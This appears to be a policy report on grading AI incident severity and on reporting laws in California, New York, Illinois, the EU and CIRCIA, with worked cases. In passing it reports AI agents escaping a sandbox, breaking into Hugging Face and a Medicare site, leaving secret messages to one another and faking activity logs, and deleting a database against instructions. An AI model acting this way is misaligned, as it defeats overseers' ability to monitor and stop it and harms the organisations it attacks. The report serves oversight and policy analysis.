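None of these scales measures whether anyone can still stop the AI system, although that may matter more than the damage so far. Official definitions of "loss of control" differ on how serious it must be. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment backed by many governments, also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". A coding agent that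 deletes a database against instructions might meet the first definition but clearly does not meet the second.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, instead propose three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and can be contained, but only with difficulty and at a high cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and has the most severe consequences possible, such as human extinction.

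To draw the boundaries, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 had enough detail for an estimate of economic damage. They plotted these by severity (how many people the event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Economic cost stands in for both. They convert it to a score from 0 to 100 with a logarithmic formula:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

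Each tenfold increase in cost adds about seven points, and $550 trillion, their figure for extinction, scores 100.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, or 62 points. The researchers took this figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. The same assessment set the threshold at only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so a planner who cared more about power stations than databases could defend a line more than ten times lower.

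The literature does little to establish where the boundary should be. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, so the boundary could move far in either direction without reclassifying any of them. Stix and colleagues say their boundaries are not exact.

The two axes are also less independent than they look, because the researchers used the same cost estimate for both. An agent that does little damage but that nobody can switch off does not clearly fit this scheme. The damage costs too little to count as bounded loss of control, but the agent doesn't fit the deviation category either, because deviations are supposed to be easy to contain.

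The degrees are still useful for deciding when national leaders need to be involved. They are too coarse for day-to-day triage, since everything from a purchase the user never approved to a billion-dollar outage is a deviation. Stix and colleagues observe that nothing in their literature survey resembled an event that had already happened, but they think some deviations could be "canaries in the coal mine" for something worse. A government that wants such warnings needs several grades below $1.4 billion.

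### Choices for an AI scale

A planner first has to choose between grading the harm that has happened and the harm that could happen. INES mostly uses actual consequences and caps near misses at level 3. That is reasonable for an event like the Vandellòs fire, which was over by the time anyone graded it. But an AI agent that is still running on other people's computers can do more damage, so a cap would keep its grade low when action is most useful. Grading by the worst conceivable outcome has the opposite problem. People can imagine almost any AI incident leading to a catastrophe, so nearly every grade would be high and people would soon ignore them. The US cyber scale's test of *likely* harm is a workable compromise, especially if it covers a fixed period, such as the next 72 hours.

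Money is too narrow a measure of severity. A single axis is easier to explain, and money lets officials compare a blackout with a data leak, but a forged police tip or a dangerous model copied to a stranger's server would count for little in money terms. With several axes, planners have to decide how to combine the grades, and the choice can change the result a lot. Suppose officials grade four things from 1 to 5. An agent that nobody can stop but that has done no damage might get 5, 1, 1 and 1, while a clumsy but contained intrusion might get 2 on all four. Both average 2, but taking the highest grade, as INES does, gives the agent a 5 and the intrusion a 2.

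Under the highest-grade rule, one wrong answer can set the whole grade, and an incident that is bad on every axis can get the same grade as one that is bad on only one. The first problem seems tolerable in an emergency, because underreacting usually does more harm than overreacting and standing down a day later. Officials can reduce the second by publishing the separate grades next to the final one.

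Grades have to be revisable, as Fukushima showed. Each grade also needs a date and a list of what officials did not yet know, so that a later change doesn't look like a cover-up. A government should be careful about which duties end when a grade falls. If a company's duty to preserve its logs ended when the incident dropped from level 3 to level 2, the company would have a reason to argue for level 2.

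Using one grade both to inform the public and to start action is probably a mistake. Officials can assign a reactor emergency class within minutes because it doesn't have to predict the eventual harm correctly, while an INES rating can be accurate because no one has to wait for it before acting. For AI emergencies, officials could set an action grade immediately and publish a final grade when the facts are in. Putting both grades on the same scale would avoid teaching people two systems.

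### An illustrative five-level scale

The scale below applies these choices to AI incidents. It is an illustration, and no government has adopted it.

| Level | Harm | Spread | Time to undo the damage | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minor | Under $1 million and no injuries | Nobody outside the operator | A day | Operator stops the system within an hour |
| 2 Moderate | $1–10 million, or minor injuries | 1–9 outside organisations, or up to 10,000 people without an essential service | A week | Within a day |
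| 3 Serious | $10–100 million, or 1–4 serious injuries | 10–99 organisations, or up to 100,000 people | A month | Within a week |
| 4 Severe | $100 million–$1 billion, or any death, or 5–50 serious injuries | 100–999 organisations, or up to 1 million people | A year | Not within a week, or copies are running where the operator cannot reach them |
| 5 Extreme | Over $1 billion, or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured | 1,000 organisations or more, or over 1 million people | Longer, or never | Every available way of stopping it has failed |

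The two highest money thresholds, $100 million and $1 billion, come from the 2011 US risk assessment and are not adjusted for inflation. Each lower threshold is a tenth of the one above it. California's law on frontier AI uses a similar casualty figure, 50 people dead or seriously injured. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The other numbers are guesses that need testing.

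Five rules turn the columns into a grade.

1. The incident takes its highest grade for harm, spread or loss of control. If people were directing the AI system themselves, as in most misuse, officials leave out the last of these.
2. If the grade for undoing the damage is higher than that, the incident goes up by one level. Without this limit, an agent that permanently deleted one family's photographs would cause a level 5 incident.
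3. A column that nobody can fill in yet counts as 2, and officials regrade the incident every 24 hours until they can fill it in.
4. A near miss takes the level it could foreseeably have reached, minus one for each safeguard that held, and never more than 3.
5. Some observations set a minimum level at once, in the manner of the reactor classes. If an agent gets into any system of a company that provides an essential service, the action grade is at least 3 until engineers have ruled out wider access.

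The action grade includes harm that officials expect in the next 72 hours if nobody intervenes. The final grade counts only what happened.

The invented water company from the beginning of this report shows how the rules interact. Suppose it supplies a city of 300,000 people, and engineers reset the pumps on Friday after 8,000 people had been without water for six hours. Repairs and losses came to $3 million.

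| Day | What people know | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A filter stops the agent from reaching the internet | 1 | It could have reached one outside organisation (level 2), and one safeguard held |
| Tuesday | The agent logs in to the billing system | 3 | Spread alone gives 2, but the minimum for essential services applies |
| Thursday | Pump settings have changed | 4 | 300,000 people may lose their water within 72 hours |
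| A month later | The investigation is complete | 2 (final) | $3 million in damage, and 8,000 people without water for six hours |

With the same activation threshold of level 3, the government activates its emergency response on Tuesday under this scale, rather than on Thursday as it did under the borrowed cyber scale. Experts are therefore already at work on Wednesday, when the evidence is thinnest. The drawback is a false alarm whenever an agent gets into a utility's billing system and does nothing else. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often it happens, and the government can reduce the burden by keeping the level 3 response small, perhaps a call between the company, the utility and a few specialists.

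The weakest part of the scale is the assumption that its columns are comparable. There is no scientific reason why 1,000 affected organisations should be at the same level as 50 deaths, and people from different countries or professions would draw the table differently. The scale also has no column for damage to institutions, which the US scale covers under public confidence and the Chinese one under social harm. An agent that quietly altered evidence in a criminal trial might reach only level 2 on this scale. A government could add a fifth column for such cases, but it would have to grade them by judgement and might be tempted to count criticism of itself as a threat to public confidence.

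## Legal triggers and deadlines for reporting an AI incident

An activation threshold only works if somebody tells the government what happened. In 2026 companies mostly decided for themselves when to do that, but three US states and the European Union now have laws requiring AI developers to report some incidents. A US federal law on cyber incidents will require some victims to report too. Legislators passed all of these laws before the year's breakouts. The newest, an EU amending regulation, dates from 8 July 2026, three days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

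### California

California's law is the oldest of the three state laws and has applied since 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires frontier developers to report incidents. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The definition does not depend on release, so it includes developers that use their models only internally.

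Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- **Stolen or altered weights.** Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophic harm.** Harm results from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised.
- **Loss of control.** Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
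- **Deception.** A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime. If a gang directed a model through a cyberattack step by step, the attack would probably not qualify, whatever the damage, because the gang would be overseeing the model.

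A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to report it to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

SB 53's 24-hour rule is a weaker early warning than it seems, because it covers only critical safety incidents, and all of these except deception require harm that has already happened. Suppose an agent has locked the staff of a chemical plant out of the controls, and a tank will overflow by evening. The plant would presumably call the fire brigade. The developer may be the only one who can stop the agent, but unless the agent has also deceived the developer, SB 53 does not require it to alert anyone until someone is hurt.

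Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, likewise single out deception as the only trigger in SB 53 that applies without confirmed harm. They criticise the law for counting stolen weights only after death, injury or property damage. But they quote the part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers, and the reporting duty is even narrower because it leaves out property damage. If a thief copied a model that cost billions of dollars to train and no one was killed or injured as a result, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft.

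The report is short and gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The law does not require the developer to say whether the incident is ongoing, who else is affected, or what it has done to stop the incident. The developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to, and has no duty to tell the victims.

Large frontier developers must also send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, whether or not an incident has occurred. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These summaries could alert officials to a dangerous model early, but only if the company has assessed the right danger.

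Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the emergency office must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. Few companies train models this large, so the office may struggle to give specifics without identifying one of them.

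Under SB 53, only large frontier developers face a penalty for failing to report, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Smaller companies that train frontier models have the same duty to report but face no fine under the law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had broader triggers. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model acting without a user's request, and the escape of a model's weights, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to bring the law closer to California's. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she proposed a 15-day deadline that would apply only to incidents that had definitely happened, but legislators held out for and won a 72-hour deadline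 and a lower standard of certainty. But the amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's list of critical safety incidents almost word for word.

The legislators therefore got faster reports of a narrower set of events. That was probably worse for emergency planners, because a report within 15 days that an agent has escaped is more useful to them than a report within 72 hours that it has killed someone.

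New York's governor signed the amendment to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the codified reporting rule, *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026), a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. New York also has California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which would have to pass anything urgent to emergency managers. Penalties for large developers reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

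Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. The law also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same list of incidents, 24-hour rule and penalties as New York's law, but a simpler 72-hour deadline that runs only from reasonable belief. The developer reports to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general at the same time. The attorney general is also the official who can sue the company for breaking the law, so lawyers will probably draft the first report, and engineers may disclose less than they would to the agency alone.

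From 2028, the Illinois law also requires an independent annual audit of whether each large developer follows its published safety framework, which must cover how the company identifies critical safety incidents. None of the three laws directly requires companies to monitor their agents, so this audit is the closest they come to checking whether companies look for incidents.

Both of the newer laws also require each large developer to give the state three named contacts. In an emergency, this could matter as much as the deadline. Australia's first notice of the Medicare breach went unread in a shared mailbox for more than a day, and a state official urgently trying to reach an AI company could have the same problem.

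### If federal reporting rules replace state ones

The three laws allow a federal reporting standard, which can be a law or a guidance document, to replace the state's own if it is at least substantially equivalent. Once a state has designated the standard and a developer has opted in, failing to meet it breaks state law. A state could therefore make voluntary federal guidance binding on the companies that choose it.

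California lets companies switch to a federal standard even if it doesn't require any reports to the state, so the state's emergency office might not learn of incidents at those companies. New York requires companies that switch to send it copies of their federal reports at the same time. Illinois accepts only federal standards that include independent audits. There is no designated federal standard yet, and Congress could also override the state laws.

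### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. One concerns AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as tools for hiring or for the safe running of a power grid, and the other concerns general-purpose models. Both rest on the definition of a "serious incident" in Article 3(49), which is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

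- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report an incident to the market surveillance authority (a national product regulator) in the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption or a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several member states. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

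The word "irreversible" narrows the two-day rule considerably. The invented water company got its pumps back after six hours, so the disruption would not qualify, even if 300,000 people had been without water. The event could still count if somebody fell seriously ill.

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 binds only the providers of high-risk systems, so it can have little practical effect before those dates, even if the article itself formally applies earlier.

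The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites late technical standards and national supervisory bodies as its reasons. It also narrows which systems count as high-risk. Some AI in critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it is a "safety component", and the amended definition depends on the provider's intended purpose. A system meant solely to improve efficiency does not count. A water company's pump-scheduling software could therefore fall outside the rules, including Article 73, even if a malfunction could cut off a city's water.

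For general-purpose models the duty already applies. Article 55 has required providers of the most capable models since August 2025 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show that they comply, turns this phrase into numbers. A signatory sends its first report within:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
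- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

The reporting period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects a causal link between its model and the incident. The company updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Of these AI rules, only the code sets a specific deadline for reporting a stolen model or a break-in, and it applies even if no one has been hurt.

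Companies that have not signed the code, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must still report without undue delay, but they can dispute what that means. Under Article 2, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. It is therefore unclear whether it covers an internal research model like the main one in the Hugging Face attack, whereas California's definition depends only on how much computing power went into training the model.

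### CIRCIA and the duty on victims

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires organisations in critical infrastructure sectors to report attacks on them to CISA. They will have 72 hours from the time they reasonably believe that a substantial cyber incident has occurred, and 24 hours after paying a ransom. If an organisation doesn't report, CISA can request the information and then issue a subpoena, which the Justice Department can ask a court to enforce.

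Nobody has to report under the law until CISA's final rule takes effect, because that rule will define which organisations and incidents the law covers. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organisations. Congress set an October 2025 deadline for the final rule, but CISA moved its target to May 2026.

CIRCIA covers attacks by AI agents like any others, because it applies regardless of who or what the attacker was. Its weakness for AI incidents is that the victim has to recognise the attack, and the victims in the Medicare, visa and Philadelphia cases did not. A duty on developers to report covers those cases better, but a country has good reason to want both duties, because victims can report attacks that developers miss by not reading their logs.

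### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident (stolen weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control, deception) | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, to a suitable authority | $1 million per violation, large developers only | 1 January 2026 |
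| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, to the emergency management agency and the attorney general | As in California | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | As in New York | 1 January 2027 |
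| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national market surveillance authorities | Serious incident (Article 3(49)) | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Set by member states | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the AI Office | Serious incident, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
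| CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure organisations, to CISA | Substantial cyber incident or ransom payment | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours after a payment | Subpoena and court enforcement | When the final rule takes effect |

### Counting casualties or judging "serious harm"

A fixed number is hard to dispute and lets companies know in advance what they have to report. SB 53 and its two successors use thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, presumably for these reasons and to reassure companies that legislators were targeting only disasters.

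The figures produce odd results next to the other triggers. Suppose terrorists use a frontier model's expert help to make a chemical weapon that kills 40 people. The developer has nothing to report under any of the three state laws, because nobody stole the weights, the model did what its users asked, and the death toll is below the threshold. But the developer must report if a model escapes its control and one person breaks a wrist. The EU code would call for a report on the 40 deaths within 10 days.

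Casualty counts are also hardest to get early in an incident, when a government most needs them. On the first day, a developer may know that its model helped someone cause harm, but not how many people are in hospital. It can honestly conclude that the threshold has not been met, and that conclusion can still be justified a week later if the developer still lacks the information.

The counting problem in the visa forms example also has legal consequences. Suppose copies of one agent get around their users' limits and empty the accounts of 200 firms, taking $10 million from each. The losses total $2 billion, but the state laws refer to a "single incident", and a developer could plausibly argue that there were 200. Gomez and colleagues contrast these laws with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which makes banks and other financial firms combine related computer incidents with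 the same root cause.

An open phrase such as "serious harm to a person's health" covers the chemical attack and can cover harms that no legislator thought of. But the company then has to decide what "serious" means, perhaps at short notice. Gomez and colleagues object that developers have no measurable threshold for serious harm. Infringements of fundamental rights are even harder to judge, since a developer would first have to work out which legal obligations are relevant and what a breach of each would look like in its data. Under such rules, cautious companies will report too much and bold ones too little, at least until regulators issue guidance and courts decide some cases.

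DORA offers a middle option. Its thresholds include effects on more than 10% of a firm's users or 100,000 clients, an outage of more than 24 hours, effects in two or more member states, and losses above €100,000. A firm can check most of these on the first day, and they are low enough that regulators hear about medium-sized failures. Similar thresholds would suit AI incidents that spread through computer systems, but would not help much with a model that gives out instructions for making weapons.

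### Waiting for harm

Requiring confirmed harm reduces the number of reports and spares companies from disclosing embarrassing weaknesses that hurt nobody. But developers often can't tell whether harm has occurred. If somebody steals a model's weights, the developer may well detect the theft but can't see what the thief does with them on other people's computers. A company could therefore comply with SB 53 and never report the theft, because nobody told it about an injury.

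Gomez and colleagues argue for a pre-harm trigger when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. Public health already has triggers like this. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must report a single case of smallpox, whatever the patient's condition. The rule works because smallpox is easy to define and no cases should occur. Stolen frontier weights also meet both conditions. "Loss of control" is harder to define, as the competing definitions show, and none of the three state laws defines it. For agents, triggers based on observable events, like those that define the reactor emergency classes, would work better.

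### When the clock starts

How a rule defines the start of a reporting deadline can matter more than the deadline's length. Suppose a frontier model that runs a warehouse's robots breaks out of its limits on 1 June, and a robot kills a worker. Staff cut the power, ending the danger. By evening the developer's engineers have logs that would persuade any reasonable person that the model was out of control, but the company's internal review does not confirm this until 20 June.

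The report would be due by 4 June in New York and Illinois, and by 11 June under the EU code if the warehouse were in Europe. In California the deadline depends on when the company "discovered" the incident. It is 16 June if that means the engineers' first evening, and 5 July if it means the review's conclusion. Route Fifty describes the Californian duty as applying only when an incident has definitely taken place, which favours the later date and would give companies a reason to review slowly.

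The New York and Illinois wording closes that gap because the test is whether the developer has learned enough facts, even if it is reluctant to draw the conclusion. As a result, the first report will sometimes be wrong. That seems acceptable if the developer can correct it, and better if the law requires the correction, as the EU code does.

The penalties are too small to change this calculation much. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that counts as large, and it is negligible for the biggest developers. The EU's 3% fine is fifteen times that share. A company will probably worry more about damage to its reputation, which depends on someone else discovering the failure.

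### How the triggers could change

Of the three states, New York can probably widen its triggers fastest. Its new office may add reporting requirements by regulation if it decides they would help safety and transparency, and these could arguably cover control incidents that hurt nobody. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, but only to those that determine which models and companies the law applies to. These do not include the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to take that up on its own initiative.

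## Testing thresholds against real incidents

Nobody can tell whether a trigger works until somebody tests it on real events. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the same group's critique of SB 53, proposes eight criteria for when an incident should go beyond national authorities to other countries, and tests them on ten incidents. That is a higher bar than telling one's own government, but the exercise exposed weaknesses that any trigger can have.

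### The eight criteria

Assessors go through the criteria in order until they reach one of three results. They can escalate the incident, alert other countries, or discard the case. Escalating starts an international response, while discarding leaves the case to the developer or national authorities.

1. Was an AI system part of the cause? If assessors are fairly sure that it was not, they discard the incident. If they are unsure, they keep it and look for more evidence.
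2. Is the field in scope? Some laws leave out military systems, for example. The framework itself is supposed to leave out nothing.
3. Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has somebody copied out the weights of a dangerous model, with no confirmation that they are contained? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to correct or shut down the system? A single yes escalates the incident, even if there is no harm yet.
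4. Does the incident share a root cause with a recent one? "Recent" means about 30 days if the same model or software is involved, 60 days if people use different systems in the same way, and 90 days if different models show the same behaviour. Assessors then add the harms together.
5. Is there harm in any of ten categories, from physical injury to damage to democratic norms? The incident escalates if one category reaches level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a scale from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.
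6. Has the harm reached two countries? If so, the incident escalates. Harm that is still spreading across borders also escalates if it is irreversible or if stopping it takes action abroad. Otherwise it produces an alert.
7. Does permanent damage in one country have consequences in others? If so, the incident escalates.
8. Was there a near miss that would have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same failure affect other developers or countries? If so, assessors send an alert.

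### The ten test cases

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese state-linked hackers used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-written news | Escalate |
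| Pro-Kremlin websites planted false stories for AI models to train on | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
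| OpenAI allegedly did not tell police about violent chats by a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

In the ricin case, no one had confirmed that the accused used AI, and he was a doctor who already knew some toxicology. This explains the result, which otherwise looks strange because help with such weapons is one of the immediate triggers. The police had the evidence of the plot, and an AI company had any chat logs. Gomez and colleagues conclude that a government should hear when a model gives dangerous help, since it is so hard to establish afterwards whether AI contributed. That is sensible, but criterion 1 would also have let them keep the case open while they looked for evidence, which seems better for an alleged poison plot.

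The military case was probably the most severe of the ten. The authors put it at level 5 and discarded it under a military exclusion, although their criteria list no excluded fields. They suggest assessors should at least refer such cases to someone else. They discarded the school shooting because the chatbot was where a warning had appeared, not a cause of the attack.

These results are weak evidence that the criteria work. The authors tested their own framework on ten cases they chose, with no independent answer key. They acknowledge that the sample is small and that other assessors might decide some cases differently. Most of the ten cases were prominent, so the test can't show how many trivial incidents would set off an alarm in an ordinary month.

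### Four ways to miss an incident

Triggers that wait for confirmed harm fail in cases like stolen weights, where the developer can't see the damage. Developers also have the least reason to report. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, recommend mapping who could observe each stage of each type of incident. Sometimes it won't be the developer. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found the Russian influence campaign, which produced no signal in any developer's systems.

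Rules that judge each event alone miss harm that builds up across many events. One fake image might be level 2 or 3, but Gomez and colleagues put the Grok images together at level 4 or 5. They contradict this elsewhere, reporting that the case never reached level 4 in any category and escalated only because it had crossed borders. If that is right, the severity scale failed on a case that led to investigations in twelve jurisdictions. They call the scale "essentially non-functional" for manipulation and psychological harm, and it gives no extra weight to child victims.

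Some legal tests take too long to apply, and the EU's test for infringements of fundamental rights is the clearest example. One proposal is to agree in advance on measurable substitutes for these tests and try them in tabletop exercises. For example, a regulator could treat a hiring tool as a possible infringement if it shortlists women at less than 80% of the rate for men, and leave the legal question for later.

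Finally, some harm is continuous. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic found severe potential for "disempowerment", such as a distorted sense of reality, in fewer than one in 1,000 of the conversations it studied. Under a rule built for single events, such harm is either a permanent emergency or not an emergency at all. Gomez and colleagues prefer the method banks use for fraud, which is to accept that some will always happen and raise the alarm when it exceeds a set level.

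### California and the Hugging Face breach

In the first big public test of a reporting law, California's SB 53 did not apply. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of a hearing on 10 August, records Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services telling legislators that the OpenAI case "did not meet the threshold". He had been asked whether the state's reporting portal had received anything yet. He did not say, but told them that what officials knew came from voluntary disclosure.

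Snow did not explain the threshold, but the main reason is clearly that nobody died or was injured and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. This was partly the legislature's choice. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that lawmakers weakened the duty to report hacking so that it covered only cases with physical harm.

News reports give a second, less convincing reason. KQED reports in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But SB 53's exclusion for evaluations covers only deception in tests designed to elicit it, and OpenAI was testing hacking. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.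 That sounds a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring.

OpenAI's duty to report would then depend on whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. I doubt a court would find that easy to decide. METR published its report 16 days after the hearing, so Snow could not have considered it. In September a spokesperson for his office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

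GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, states that OpenAI notified EU authorities. A company spokesperson had told Bloomberg in July that OpenAI was in contact with law enforcement.

### Two breakouts, step by step

Gomez and colleagues wrote their paper before the summer's breakouts, so the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents are a fairer test than their own cases. The table applies the eight criteria on the day OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face incident and on the day its security team had a written record of the Medicare breach. The answers are judgements based on public facts. Assessors would normally stop at the first criterion that leads to escalation, but the later rows show what would have happened if it had not.

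| Criterion | Hugging Face, 20 July | Medicare, 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI a cause | Yes, high confidence | Yes, high confidence |
| 2. In scope | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Immediate trigger | Yes, because OpenAI could not yet confirm that it had every agent under control | No, because the agent's run was presumably long over |
| 4. Pattern | Yes, agents had taken over an OpenAI server six days before the attack | Yes, the Hugging Face attack began 22 days later |
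| 5. Harm | Stolen credentials and code, about level 3 | Non-public files opened, about level 2 |
| 6. Spread | No confirmed harm abroad, but possibly still spreading, so an alert | Alone, one country and no longer spreading; grouped with Hugging Face, two countries, so escalate |
| 7. Permanent damage with effects abroad | None known | None known |
| 8. Near miss | Alert, since agents with that access might have tampered with software that others download | Alone, no |
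| **Result** | **Escalate** | **Discard alone, escalate if grouped** |

The Hugging Face result depends on the word "confirmed" in criterion 3. On 20 July OpenAI might have answered that it could shut down its own models at any time, which would have produced an alert. Nine days later it found a version it had missed. Two weeks earlier, when agents took over the internal server, the criteria would have produced an alert at most, and only if OpenAI's staff had recognised how serious the near miss was.

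The Medicare result is more worrying. An American company's agent broke into an Australian government website, yet the case does not meet the criteria unless somebody groups it with another. Criterion 6 covers action abroad only while harm is still spreading. By August the harm had stopped, but Australia still needed information that only a foreign company had. Adding a question about whether the *investigation* needs help from abroad would improve the framework.

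The legal triggers are quicker to apply. Neither breach involved stolen weights, catastrophic harm, or loss of control that injured someone, so the only California trigger that might apply is deception. Even that is arguable only for the Hugging Face breach, since nothing public suggests that the Medicare agent deceived OpenAI.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act does not apply to either breach, because the agents were not high-risk systems under the Act. OpenAI has signed the EU code, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the code, a report on the Hugging Face breach would be due by 25 July and one on the Medicare breach by 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia. But OpenAI could argue that the Medicare breach was not "serious", or that the code does not cover an internal test. The second argument is weaker for the Hugging Face breach,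 which involved a commercial model.

On the illustrative five-level scale, the two cases look like this. The clock for loss of control starts when the operator discovers the problem.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 2, cost unknown | 2, cost unknown |
| Spread | 2, at least two outside organisations | 2, one outside organisation |
| Time to undo the damage | 2, unknown | 2, unknown |
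| Loss of control | 2 on 20 July, 3 from 21 July, 4 after the discovery of 29 July | 1, the run was over |
| Minimum for essential services | Does not apply | 3 until officials rule out wider access |
| **Action grade** | **2, rising to 3 and then 4** | **3** |
| **Final grade** | **4** | **2** |

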